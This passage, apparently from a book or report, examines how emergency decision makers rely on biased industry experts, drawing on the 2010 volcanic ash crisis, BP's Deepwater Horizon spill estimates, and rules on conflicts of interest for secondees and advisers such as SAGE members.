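Suppose the operator has sealed gauge records that prove the state. If they prove that full pressure is safe, the engineer will produce them, so silence means that the state is below 1. An engineer whose records prove 0.95 will then want to produce them too, to avoid being taken for someone with worse news. The same reasoning applies to every lower state, so only an engineer whose records prove that the line must be shut has nothing to gain from producing them. The official learns the truth without having to trust the operator, and has no reason to hand over the decision.

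This requires the official to know that the records exist and that the operator has them. If the explosion might have destroyed them, an engineer with bad news can claim that it did. The official also has to treat silence as bad news and act on it, which takes nerve when the company says the data are still on their way. Someone on the official's side also has to be able to read the records.

Most real advice falls between claims an adviser can falsify without penalty and claims the adviser can prove. An engineer, for example, takes a greater risk by giving a false gauge reading than by shading a forecast. Kartik's work on lying costs covers such cases, and it suggests that an emergency body should get as much as it can from a company as records and readings, and rely less on the company's summary of them.

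### A second expert

Whether a second opinion is a useful safeguard depends on the second expert's interests. In *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001), a decision maker consults two experts in turn, and the second hears the first's advice. Consulting both always helps if they lean in opposite directions, but is never better than consulting one if they lean the same way. A single round never reveals everything the experts know, but a longer debate in which they can rebut each other may.

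In the pipeline case, a second engineer from another gas company might share the operator's wish for high pressure and would have little reason to expose an exaggeration, while an expert working for the insurer of the nearest houses would have a strong reason to do so. By this standard, JPMorgan was a poor check on Goldman in 2008, because both stood to gain from a public rescue of AIG. Airlines and aircraft engine makers are a more promising pair when volcanic ash closes airspace, because grounded flights cost airlines money and engine makers have more to fear from a failure in the air.

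Two experts with the same bias can still be useful if they report separately. Wolitzky describes an arrangement in which both report at the same time and, if they disagree, the decision maker does something that neither of them wants. Each then tells the truth if they expect the other to. But this assumes that neither makes honest mistakes and that they haven't agreed on a story beforehand. If two engineers read a gauge differently, the official may have to choose a bad policy. Asking experts separately, before they have heard each other's answers, is still worthwhile.

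Credibility also depends on the question asked. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which good it is, so the buyer learns nothing from praise for both. But the seller can credibly say which is better, which raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and leaves both sides better off. Similarly, an operator that wants to keep the whole line running might still be believable about which of two sections is weaker. That no longer holds if one section earns the operator more, and Wolitzky doubts that such answers stay informative when the adviser has even a slight preference.

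### What the model leaves out

The engineer in the model knows the state exactly, but real experts are often sincerely mistaken, as AIG seems to have been about how much cash it needed. Such errors can lead to a bad decision whether the official follows the engineer's advice or lets the engineer decide. But an official who keeps the decision can combine the engineer's view with other information and change course when the estimate changes.

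The model also leaves out professional norms. An engineer may refuse to shade a safety figure out of pride or fear of losing a licence, and so may be much less biased than the employer. This is a good reason to hear from the engineer rather than the company's lawyer. But the employer usually decides whom to send, and can pick someone whose sincere opinion happens to suit it.

The model also leaves out the people living next to the pipeline. Neither side's loss has to include harm to them, so a decision that suits both sides could still be bad for the town. Squared error treats a pressure that is 0.05 too high as no worse than one that is 0.05 too low, although the first might burst the pipe and the second might only leave some houses cold. When the official hands over the decision, the pressure is nearly always too high. Listening to advice instead can produce larger errors, but an official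 who hears "high" can choose 0.47, the bottom of the range, rather than 0.73 to be safe.

Finally, the official and the engineer meet only once. A company that expects to deal with the same regulator for twenty years has a reason to be truthful, since the regulator could distrust it for years after one exposed lie. But that reason is weakest when the company's survival is in doubt, so a firm that has been honest about small things for years can still lie when the truth would ruin it.

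## When only the firms have the data: volcanic ash and Deepwater Horizon

In the pipeline model, the engineer always knows the right pressure. But when ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull drifted over Europe in April 2010, jet engine makers did not know how much ash their engines could take, and regulators had nobody better to ask. Britain reopened its airspace at 22:00 on 20 April. The same evening, oil and gas burst out of a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. This time people could collect the information they needed, but BP controlled the well, the equipment and the underwater cameras.

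### Why nobody had a safe level of ash

Volcanic ash melts inside a jet engine into something like sticky glass, which can choke the airflow and block the cooling holes. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines in ash from an Indonesian volcano, and in 1989 the same thing happened to a KLM 747 over Alaska. Both crews recovered enough power to land. International guidance for airlines was to "avoid, avoid, avoid" ash at any concentration, according to *A history of ash and aviation* by the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA).

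This rule caused little disruption while aircraft could fly around the ash, but it removed any pressure to find out how much ash was safe. Ulrich Kueppers, a volcanologist in Munich, explained in Morton's *Of airplanes and ash clouds* (2017) that airlines left testing to the engine makers, who said that no regulation required it. Scientists had spent years asking for a safe threshold. William Voss, president of the Flight Safety Foundation, wrote in its *Forgotten Lesson* (2010) that "no one was allowed to offer a number" because companies and governments feared the liability.

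Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock interviewed senior staff at the CAA, the Met Office, the Irish regulator and two airlines to study how interest groups shaped the 2010 ash crisis (*Risk, interest groups and the definition of crisis*, 2013). According to Breaking Travel News' *New study reveals economic pressures during 2010 ash cloud*, they found that before the eruption, regulators had asked the airline industry to discuss changing the standards, and the industry had not responded.

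### 14 to 20 April

The CAA's record begins on Wednesday 14 April, when the eruption grew stronger and a crisis group led by the CAA met for the first time. The ash reached Scotland early on Thursday. NATS, the air traffic control company, followed the international guidance and announced that from midday it would not guide commercial flights through contaminated airspace. Six Met Office laser instruments detected ash overhead, and a test aircraft went up to look for it.

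On Friday the CAA began holding international conference calls with almost 100 organisations to work out whether aircraft could safely fly through slightly more ash than the guidance allowed. On Saturday the forecast showed no improvement, and an aircraft operator in Penzance found ash on an airframe after landing. On Sunday the engine makers asked for more data on likely ash levels before they would agree to a new limit. British Airways also made a test flight, and an aircraft carrying instruments checked the conditions.

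By Monday, overnight work in the US suggested that a solution might be possible, and European transport ministers agreed to divide airspace into three bands by the amount of ash. Some engine makers still had not agreed to a higher tolerance. At an emergency meeting at 17:30 on Tuesday, the CAA's board accepted a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air, with inspections of engines and airframes between flights. Nine engine makers publicly supported the new limit.

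The closures across Europe had cancelled around 100,000 flights and grounded up to 10 million passengers, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The airlines' trade association put the industry's losses at $1.8 billion.

### Airlines and engine makers

The airlines were losing money every day and wanted to fly. Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock found that the larger ones pressed their case in the media so successfully that the public blamed regulators for following an international protocol. An engine maker had much less to gain from reopening the airspace, and would have been an obvious target for lawsuits if an engine had failed at an ash concentration it had approved.

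Engine makers also had a commercial reason to be careful, because ash can shorten an engine's life without making it unsafe. In the press report *Volcano ash flight ban 'might have ended sooner'*, Andrew Haines, the CAA's chief executive, suspected that commercial and safety concerns had both contributed to the makers' hesitation, though he called this speculation. He also said that the response would have been different if the makers had given their assurances at the start.

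Airlines and engine makers had opposing interests, but this was of limited help to regulators because neither side had good test data. An airline could send up an aircraft and show that it landed safely, but one safe flight is weak evidence about the risk across thousands of flights. The makers' eventual agreement was more informative because they had a reason to refuse. But they were also under pressure, since the airlines were their customers.

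### Where the 2 milligrams came from

In the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Latest statement from CAA Chief Executive*, Haines denied that airlines had pushed the CAA into its decision. He said the CAA had led the international work and had reached evidence-based limits in 96 hours, a process that often takes years.

Rory Clarkson, an engineer at Rolls-Royce, gave Morton a different explanation for the 2-milligram limit. The forecast boundary between 1 and 2 milligrams ran across Heathrow. A limit of 1 milligram would have kept Heathrow closed and let aircraft land at Gatwick but not take off. A limit of 2 milligrams opened both airports, "so that's where they drew the line".

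Both accounts could be partly right. The CAA organised the calls and insisted on getting the makers' agreement while airlines were attacking it in public. But if Clarkson is right, the regulators picked a number that would solve the problem, and the makers then decided whether they could accept it. Pandemic planners had done something similar when they assumed a fatality rate that the health service could plan for. The CAA's claim to have led the work is easier to believe than its claim that the evidence produced the limit.

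Vincent Brannigan, of the University of Maryland's engineering school, was stuck in Frankfurt at the time and called the affair "a slow motion regulatory science disaster". Brannigan's *Alice's Adventures in Volcano Land* (2017) refers in its subtitle to the "use and abuse" of expert knowledge. Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock were more measured but concluded that commercial pressure had forced a change to international safety guidelines within days. They noted that some observers thought protecting airlines from disruption had replaced protecting passengers as the priority.

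Commercial pressure can also push regulators towards a better rule. Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock themselves report that people had for years considered the old guidance too cautious. Later evidence has mostly supported the new limit. Marianne Guffanti, of the US Geological Survey, knew of about ten cases in which crews or engineers found ash in engines after the 2010 flights, but none of the engines had noticeable problems in the air. NASA and its partners later fed ash into a working engine. At 1 milligram per cubic metre, the engine showed wear but performed normally. At 10 milligrams, its performance fell, but it was still running after 14 hours. These results are reassuring about the decision, but nobody had them when the CAA's board met.

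The limit also depended on a second uncertain number, the amount of ash in the air. The Met Office forecast this with a computer model, but Larry Mastin, a modeller at the US Geological Survey, told Morton that modellers weren't confident enough to say where the air was safe. Ed Pooley, an air safety consultant, later put the highest concentration over Europe that spring at about 0.3 milligrams, far below the new limit. Yet the CAA says ash exceeded the limit over parts of the UK for several days in early May, and airports in Scotland and Northern Ireland closed again. If Pooley was right, an accurate forecast might have kept them open.

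SAGE does not appear in the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) record of the six days, and it seems to have had little to do with the 2-milligram limit. According to the CAA, John Beddington, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, later led a group that studied how to use ash measurements to improve the forecasts. Government scientists could do that work themselves, but they still needed the manufacturers to tell them how much ash an engine could tolerate.

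### Airlines make their own case

The rule now leaves more of the judgment to airlines. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *Managing ash in UK airspace* cites engine makers' advice that short flights through 0.2 to 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air should not significantly reduce safety margins. Above 2 milligrams, a UK airline needs a safety case accepted by the CAA, which sets out the dangers, the airline's limitations and its precautions, with advice from the makers of its aircraft and engines. When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011, European airlines cancelled 900 of 90,000 planned flights, although the disruption lasted only a few days.

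A speaker at an event reported by Business Travel News (2011) observed that the new zones moved risk management from regulators to operators, as operators had wanted. This may partly be capture, but the CAA depends on the industry's knowledge under either arrangement, and it can question a safety case far more thoroughly in a quiet month than during a crisis. Voss had criticised an earlier American version in which regulators left the decision to airlines, and the airlines, with no better information, left it to their pilots. Engine makers have since tried to supply that information. Clarkson and others put the maximum safe dose between 1 milligram for four hours and 4 milligrams for one hour.

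### BP's well

*Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, describes how BP ran the repair. BP wrote each procedure. Officials from the Coast Guard and the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, checked it for hazards, and a Coast Guard admiral gave final approval. For the first month, the officials did not try to judge whether a plan was likely to work or whether another would be better.

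MMS had at most five people in Houston to oversee BP's work. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the engineering meetings he was meant to attend. He thought the industry had ten times the agency's expertise. When senior officials asked two MMS employees what they would do if the government took over the repair, both said they would hire a major oil company.

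So the government could legally reject a plan but had very little ability to identify its flaws. This was an unusually clear case of informational dependence, because BP had caused the emergency, was running the response and was the main source of information about both.

### From 1,000 barrels a day to 60,000

The size of the leak mattered to BP because US pollution fines depend partly on the number of barrels spilled. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, another staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, traces the official estimates, which began far too low.

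| Date in 2010 | Official estimate (barrels a day) | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Up to 1,000 | Apparently BP, with no supporting documents |
| 28 April | 5,000 | A government scientist's one-page calculation |
| 27 May | 12,000 to 19,000, possibly 25,000 | The new Flow Rate Technical Group |
| 10 June | 25,000 to 30,000, within limits of 20,000 and 40,000 | The group's analysis of video |
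| 15 June | 35,000 to 60,000 | The group's work for the low end, and a team under Energy Secretary Steven Chu for the high end |
| 2 August | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 | Pressure readings from the cap that closed the well |

The scientist behind the second estimate worked for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). He assumed that fluid was leaving a hole 40 centimetres wide at 15 centimetres a second, or about 10,000 barrels a day, and that half of it was oil. But he thought the speed could be anything from 7 to 30 centimetres a second, which would give between about 2,400 and 10,000 barrels of oil a day. He also left out a second leak from a kink in the pipe. He called the figure very rough and meant it as a warning that 1,000 barrels was much too low. It remained the official estimate for a month.

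Outsiders made better estimates with less information. On 1 May the oceanographer Ian MacDonald used a Coast Guard map of the slick to estimate 26,500 barrels a day. On 12 May BP released 30 seconds of video from the end of the broken pipe, and within a day three scientists had produced much higher figures. One of them, Steven Wereley of Purdue University, used software to track billows in the plume from frame to frame. Assuming that half of the fluid was oil, he estimated about 36,000 barrels a day. He raised his estimate to about 50,000 after BP released video of the second leak. BP told a radio network that nobody could estimate the flow accurately.

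In testimony published by Mother Jones, MacDonald said that technicians working for BP had been calculating discharge rates in confidential memos since 27 April. An internal BP document gave an expected range of 5,000 to 40,000 barrels a day and a theoretical maximum of 60,000. BP gave Congress that maximum at a briefing on 4 May. Federal officials also withheld figures. The Coast Guard had received worst-case estimates of 64,000 to 110,000 barrels a day as early as 23 April. Officials said they were preparing for the worst case but would not say what it was, and commission staff heard that the White House budget office had refused NOAA permission to publish its worst-case models.

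The government set up the Flow Rate Technical Group on 19 May under Marcia McNutt, director of the US Geological Survey, and recruited Wereley, one of the government's critics. The group's first estimate was still low, partly because of how it reported its results. The 25,000 it reported was the top of a range of *minimum* estimates. Several members had calculated maximums above 50,000, but the group did not publish them. It said the video was too poor to support a reliable upper limit, but readers could easily mistake the published range for the full range of possibilities.

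The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution produced a better measurement. BP had approached the institution on 1 May about work that would have included measuring the flow, then cancelled to concentrate on another attempt to contain the oil. On 31 May, with the Coast Guard's help, a Woods Hole team measured both leaks with sonar and acoustic sensors, and later calculated a flow of 59,200 barrels of oil a day. The government released the team's early results on 10 June, but in cubic metres per second, and the press overlooked them.

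In mid-June, Chu's team estimated the flow at about 60,000 barrels a day, using a pressure gauge that it had made BP install in a loose cap over the well. The gauge may not have been working. When lightning stopped the ship that was collecting oil from the cap, the pressure should have jumped, but the reading barely moved. One official thought the gauge had probably clogged and frozen in place. The June estimate may therefore have been right partly by luck. The final estimate rests on better gauges in the tight-fitting cap that BP installed in July, and independent scientists using other methods reached a similar total of about five million barrels. BP suggested the government's total was 20% to 50% too high.

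### What the low figures cost

The clearest harm was to the "top kill", BP's attempt in late May to force the oil back down by pumping heavy mud into the well. Paul Tooms, BP's vice president of engineering, recalled that it was unlikely to work if more than 15,000 barrels a day were flowing. Government engineers had modelled it with a flow of 5,000 barrels a day. On the day it began, a BP engineer told a senior official that the limit was 13,000, and the official replied that a new estimate was about to put the minimum flow at 12,000 to 25,000. BP made three attempts in three days, pumping at up to 80 barrels a minute, and all of them failed.

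BP then seems to have misjudged why the top kill failed. It told the government that the mud had probably escaped through damaged safety disks in the well's casing. If so, sealing the top might force oil out through the surrounding rock and up through the seabed, where it would be very hard to contain. BP had earlier suggested closing the well with a new set of valves if the top kill failed, but BP and the government now dropped that idea and concentrated on collecting the oil. Several government scientists later thought it more likely that the flow had been too strong for the mud.

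A correct estimate in May might therefore have led to an earlier cap, though nobody can be sure. Government scientists had doubts about BP's explanation but thought it plausible enough to take seriously. BP and its critics also disagreed about whether more ships were available to collect oil, so it is unclear how much a higher estimate would have sped up collection. Those responsible for the clean-up insisted that they had always planned for the worst case.

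Bud's Offshore Energy, an industry blog, blames Chu instead, arguing that he stopped the top kill over the objections of BP's engineers and so prolonged the spill by 48 days. But BP executives and government advisers both told the commission's staff that they had agreed to stop after the third attempt.

### How Chu's team gained a check on BP

On 10 May, President Obama told Chu, a Nobel-winning physicist, to form a team. Two days later Chu and several prominent scientists met BP in Houston. Some had worked on drilling or oil fires, but others had to learn the subject as they went. Chu had proposed using gamma rays to look inside the failed blowout preventer, the stack of valves meant to seal the well. According to Scientific American's *How Science Stopped BP's Gulf of Mexico Oil Spill*, the images showed that the preventer's cutting rams had not fully closed.

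At first, the team had no formal place in the chain of command. Engineers from the national laboratories worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's building and MMS staff on the third, and one MMS employee spent over two months in Houston without dealing with the laboratory engineers. BP answered requests for data but volunteered little, so officials had to know what to ask for.

On the night the top kill ended, BP's engineers met privately to work out what had gone wrong. Lars Herbst of MMS and Coast Guard admiral Kevin Cook walked in and said they had a right to be there. From then on, BP had to present its plans to Chu's advisers, who made it consider and prepare for worst cases. On 19 June the Coast Guard formally required BP to submit pending containment decisions for review, and in July Admiral Thad Allen, who led the national response, required BP to get his approval for major steps.

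Tooms complained that the scientists slowed the work and did not understand risk as engineers do. Some of the government's engineers partly agreed, because they had spent a lot of time disproving the advisers' ideas and investigating readings from the faulty gauge. But the advisers also had good ideas. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, was the first to suggest collecting oil through two side pipes on the blowout preventer, which BP later did.

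In June the government also began asking BP's competitors for advice, often on calls with thirty or more people. BP thought its rivals had a conflict of interest, and some officials discounted their advice. The rivals worried about legal liability, and one participant rarely saw the confidential data he needed to give a good answer.

In *Applications of science and engineering to quantify and control the Deepwater Horizon oil spill*, McNutt, Chu and colleagues (2012) concluded that government science had made BP's plans more transparent and given officials confidence that the plans had been thoroughly checked. They were assessing their own work, but the events of July give some support to their conclusion.

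### Whether to keep the well shut

By 12 July BP had installed a tight-fitting cap that could close the well completely, and planned to test whether the well would hold. About two hours before the test, Exxon and Shell raised risks that neither BP nor the government had considered. Allen postponed the test for a day while government scientists consulted other experts, who judged the risks manageable.

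The government and BP had agreed beforehand how to interpret the pressure in the closed well. Below 6,000 pounds per square inch (psi), a serious leak into the rock was likely, and BP would have to reopen the well within six hours. Above 7,500 psi, the well could stay shut for the full 48 hours of the test. Between those pressures, the result was ambiguous and the well could stay shut for 24 hours. Scientists had calculated that about 100,000 barrels would have to leak into the rock before oil reached the seabed, and the government set its limit for the leak at 20,000.

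BP closed the cap on the afternoon of 15 July, and the pressure rose to just over 6,600 psi. One government scientist's model implied that 3,500 barrels a day were leaking into the rock. Garwin argued for stopping the test at once. After an hour and a half, Chu's advisers agreed that BP should reopen the well, and nobody at their meeting seems to have argued against it.

BP wanted to keep the well shut and telephoned Herbst, who looked at the data and agreed to leave it closed overnight. Cook then reminded the senior officials that they had foreseen a reading like this and had agreed to allow 24 hours, and that argument prevailed. Waiting was also sensible given the numbers, since a leak of 3,500 barrels a day would have taken almost six days to reach the government's limit, but there was a danger that the model might be wrong.

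Meanwhile a US Geological Survey scientist at BP's headquarters photographed the pressure curve with his phone and sent the picture to Paul Hsieh, a colleague in California. BP had warned staff and officials not to share the results because they could move its share price, though it allowed exceptions for the work itself. Hsieh spent the night building a model of the oil reservoir and found that the spill had drained the reservoir enough to explain the low pressure without any significant leak. The next morning he and BP separately argued that the well was probably intact. Officials decided to keep it closed and review the decision every six hours, and BP never had to reopen it.

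The independent advisers were wrong that night, and if they had been able to give orders, oil would have started flowing into the Gulf again. BP was right to want the well kept shut, but if it had decided alone, officials would have had only its word that this was safe. The agreed 24 hours gave Hsieh, who did not work for BP, time to produce a model that gave officials a second explanation.

### What outsiders could measure

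During the oil spill, outsiders could estimate the flow once they had a video, a satellite image or permission to lower a sensor, and an estimate from 30 seconds of footage improved on the official figure within a day. The effect of ash on jet engines was harder to estimate. Government scientists could measure how much ash was in the air, but few people could afford to destroy an engine costing $20 million to $50 million in a test. A power to demand companies' records would have helped in the Gulf in April, but it would have done little for the CAA, because the engine makers had hardly any test results.

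Independence also did not protect the government's advisers from the kind of caution that held back the engine makers. Neither group would have gained much from taking the risk, and both could expect some of the blame if it went badly. In each case, waiting mostly harmed other people: stranded passengers in one, fishermen on the Gulf coast in the other.

The CAA's board formally decided on the ash limit, but it had waited for the engine makers, so they had something close to a veto. In the Gulf, the government could always have refused BP's plans, but it needed its own scientists to use that power well. More than five weeks passed between those scientists' first meeting with BP and the order that made their review of its plans compulsory, while the whole ash crisis lasted six days.

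## Industry staff inside government and the rules on their interests

During the oil spill, officials had to walk into a private BP meeting to find out why the top kill had failed. A government can avoid this by hiring or borrowing people from the industry to work for the public. These staff can tell officials things they would not have known to ask about. But they may own shares in the firms concerned, or expect to return to those firms after the emergency.

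### From witness to head of an operation

An expert seat is any formal role through which an outside specialist takes part in an emergency body's work. The table lists five common kinds, from least to most powerful.

| Expert seat | What the person does | What the body gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | Answers questions, then leaves | Facts about a particular firm or site | Selective answers that nobody can check |
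| Adviser | Joins the discussion and interprets the evidence | A view of what the facts mean | A lean towards the industry that looks like professional opinion |
| Secondee, lent by an employer | Does the daily work of a public office | Working knowledge and contacts | Loyalty to the firm that will take the person back |
| Voting member | Shares in the decision | Expert scrutiny right up to the vote | A firm's employee ruling on a rival or a customer |
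| Head of an operation | Sets the strategy and picks the staff | Speed, and access to company bosses | One person's blind spots and friendships affecting everything |

Giving an expert a more powerful role doesn't always bring in more knowledge. A witness can report a gauge reading as well as the head of an operation can. A powerful role helps more with knowledge that is hard to put into an answer, such as which supplier is likely to let the government down, and with problems that nobody has thought to ask about. A body that needs only facts about one site can get most of the benefit from a witness, at much less risk.

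### Four tools

Governments mostly use four tools to manage the interests of staff who come from industry. Disclosure means declaring an interest, recusal means staying out of matters that involve it, and divestment means selling or giving up the holding. A waiver, like the ones Paulson obtained in 2008, lets the person work on a matter despite the interest.

Only divestment removes an adviser's financial interest. Recusal leaves the interest but keeps the adviser out of the decision. Disclosure and waivers let the adviser take part with the interest intact. Disclosure relies on listeners to take the interest into account, and a waiver relies on the judgment of the official who signs it.

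The UK Food Standards Agency's *The FSA approach to managing the interests of its external scientific advisers*, updated in July 2026, counts an interest as a conflict only if it relates specifically to the subject of the advice and could pull the advice away from the evidence. Someone who once reviewed the same evidence for another organisation has an interest but no conflict, whereas someone assessing a product that their employer owns has both. Advisers should declare relevant interests from the past five years, and earlier ones if they still matter. They should also declare any stake in a competitor of the company under discussion.

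The agency's most useful idea for emergencies is partial recusal. An adviser who worked on the research under discussion may make a factual statement about it and then take no further part in that agenda item. This would suit the chemical company's engineer at SAGE, who could say what was in the sheds and leave before the discussion of evacuation.

US federal law is stricter. Section 208 of the criminal code makes it a crime for executive branch employees to take part personally and substantially in a matter that affects their own financial interests, or those of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer. An employee with such an interest can sell it, stay out of the matter or seek a waiver. An ordinary waiver requires a finding that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the employee's work. Advisory committee members can get a waiver if the need for their services outweighs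 the potential conflict. People who have to sell can apply to postpone the capital gains tax if they reinvest in neutral assets such as a diversified fund.

The law covers temporary and unpaid employees as well as permanent ones, but it generally does not cover contractors.

### GSK shares and SAGE's register

Patrick Vallance ran research and development at the drug company GSK before he became the UK's chief scientific adviser. In July 2020 the government agreed to buy 60 million doses of a vaccine that GSK was helping to develop. In September newspapers reported that Vallance held about £600,000 of GSK shares. According to Research Professional News, the shares were a deferred bonus. Executives usually cannot sell such a bonus before it falls due, so Vallance may not have been able to sell the shares easily.

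The government replied that ministers took the commercial decisions on vaccines and Vallance had no input into them. If so, recusal kept him out of any decision to buy from GSK, while ministers could still use his knowledge of making vaccines. He remained involved in vaccine policy, because he had set up the Vaccine Taskforce and chaired its outside advisers. That seems a reasonable balance, but the public learned of the arrangement only after journalists had found his GSK shares.

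John Bell, an Oxford professor who advised the taskforce and led work on testing, was in a similar position. According to *Conflicts of interest among the UK government's covid-19 advisers*, the BMJ's investigation, Bell owned £773,000 of shares in Roche, which sold the government £13.5 million of antibody tests in May 2020. After the deal, he said on television and radio that the tests were a major step forward. Public Health England found them unreliable. Bell said that he had played no part in the purchase, had not known of it until the contract was signed, and had given the government "a long list of my interests".

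Even if that is right, a declaration in a government file did not help people watching the news, who needed to know about the shares to judge the praise. The business department also told the BMJ that Bell belonged only to the taskforce's expert advisory group, although its press release had named him as a member of the taskforce. A department cannot easily apply different rules to advisers and members if it is unsure which of them someone is.

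SAGE's participants had to declare their interests too, but when the BMJ asked to see the forms, the Government Office for Science supplied a blank one. Vallance had argued in April that secrecy about SAGE protected its members from lobbying. Rob Weissman, president of the campaign group Public Citizen, answered that companies always know who the advisers are, so secrecy hides their names only from the public. Weissman probably overstated this, but a company with staff in Whitehall every week has a better chance of finding out than a member of the public.

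The BMJ published its article on 9 December 2020. According to its web page, *COVID-19* (2020), the register was first published on 11 December, almost eleven months after SAGE's first meeting on the virus. The article may not have been the cause, because officials had already been looking for a lawful way to publish. Participants had to declare interests relevant to the meetings they attended, and officials updated the register until March 2022. A register like this is easy to start on the first day of an emergency, and waiting until the eleventh month makes it much less useful.

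### An experiment with jars of coins

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosing interests can make matters worse. An emergency body may still be tempted to do nothing else, because disclosure is quick and easy.

The researchers assigned about 150 students to be either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in several jars, each of which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could study the jars up close, and each sent an estimator a suggested figure. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more if the estimator was accurate, while others earned more if the estimator guessed high. The researchers told only some of the estimators with conflicted advisers about the conflict.

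Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those whose conflict was disclosed suggested about $24. The estimators' guesses averaged about $14, $17 and $18 respectively. Disclosure led advisers to add another $4, and estimators discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to cancel the increase. Estimators earned the least, and advisers the most, when the conflict was disclosed.

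The researchers offered two explanations. Advisers, like the engineer in the pipeline model, may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel that exaggerating is fair once they have given a warning. The official in the pipeline model knows exactly how much to subtract, but the students did not, and a minister probably wouldn't either.

Later experiments had more mixed results. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted advice less after hearing of a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. This is a reason for the secretariat to read out participants' interests and for ministers to decide after the expert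 has left.

Disclosure can also change what advisers do beforehand. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and their advice improved. This helps with standing advisers who can sell their shares before an emergency, but not with someone the government calls in at short notice. Sah later found that disclosure reduced bias when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put the client first, as in medicine, but could increase bias in business settings that lacked such a norm.

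None of these studies involved emergency advisers, and the students with the coins had no colleagues to correct them and no reputation to lose. SAGE has other experts who can challenge a suspect figure. The experiments are a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone, but they don't justify keeping interests secret.

### The dollar-a-year men

During the Second World War, the US government needed people who knew how to run factories but employed very few. It borrowed hundreds of executives from industry, who worked in Washington for a token dollar a year while their companies kept paying their salaries. These executives, who were effectively secondees, helped decide which factories would stop making cars and refrigerators and who would get scarce metals.

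Before most of these executives arrived, Senator Harry Truman of Missouri was worried about where the defence money was going. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, Congress had hastily appropriated more than $10.5 billion, and Truman warned against awarding contracts "on the basis of friendship or political affiliation". On 1 March 1941 the Senate unanimously created an investigating committee, which he chaired.

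The committee soon found that officials had relied on Alcoa, until then the only American producer of new aluminium, to tell them whether the country would have enough for its aircraft. Alcoa had assured them that it would, but the supply turned out to be far too small. The company had a reason to be reassuring, since a shortage would have led the government to support competitors.

In January 1942 the committee attacked the Office of Production Management, where many of the dollar-a-year men worked, and complained of "too few plans" and of lobbyists. It worried that people on a company's payroll would see things as large companies did, and would hesitate to push for measures that hurt the industries they meant to return to. Kwak would call this cultural capture. The committee did not accuse the executives in general of dishonesty, but it wanted them to cut their company ties and work for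 a government salary.

The government relied on recusal instead, barring the executives from decisions that directly affected their own companies. This rule would have stopped a steel executive from giving his own mill a contract, but not from helping to decide whether the country needed more steel mills, a decision that mattered far more to his employer. Paulson's promise about Goldman Sachs was too narrow in the same way.

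President Roosevelt replaced the office that month with a War Production Board under Donald Nelson, a former executive of the retailer Sears, Roebuck. Nelson told the committee that he could not do without the dollar-a-year men, and that many of them could not meet their mortgages and other commitments on a government salary. The committee disliked the practice but let him continue. In March, Robert Guthrie, the head of the board's textile branch, resigned and accused its industry men of delaying the switch from civilian to military production.

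American factories went on to produce an enormous quantity of weapons, so the borrowed executives can hardly be called a failure. Nobody knows how much their ties to industry delayed production or how much their experience sped it up. But Truman's Senate committee had the power to investigate them. The American Mercury (1942) reported that Truman heard of a plan to pay $1.5 million for one man's interest in something the government was taking over. He said his committee might have to look into it, and the man got $175,000. A recusal rule would not have caught this unless someone had declared the interest.

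### Votes on the Cyber Safety Review Board

Industry staff had a vote on the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security launched in 2022 to investigate serious hacks. Its 15 members included federal officials and people from Google, Verizon and the security company Palo Alto Networks. It reviewed incidents after the worst was over, so it had more time than an emergency body does.

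The US Cyber Safety Review Board's hardest case was the 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud email, in which hackers linked to China read the messages of senior US officials, including the Commerce Secretary. The board's deputy chair was Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, which sells a competing email service. The board handled conflicts through recusal, and Dmitri Alperovitch, who had co-founded the security company CrowdStrike and left it in 2020, served as acting deputy chair for the review.

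In its 2024 report, the board found that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the hack on its website. Microsoft admitted to the board in November 2023 that the explanation was wrong, but did not correct it until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Members who understood how the stolen key should have worked were probably better at asking those questions than generalists would have been.

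Recusal made the criticism more credible, since Microsoft could not easily dismiss it as the work of Google. It also deprived the board of someone who knew from the inside how a large cloud company protects its keys. The board could do without that person because it had other technical members. In a small industry, recusing every rival might leave nobody qualified to advise. BP's competitors, for example, were among the few who could judge whether its plan for the Gulf well would work.

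Critics told a Senate hearing in January 2024 that part-time members with jobs in the industry were too exposed to conflicts of interest, and some wanted full-time investigators. But the board ended when the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees in January 2025. At the time, the board was investigating how Chinese hackers had got into American telephone networks. Rules on members' shares and employers do not protect an inquiry from a government that can dismiss its members.

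### A venture capitalist runs the Vaccine Taskforce

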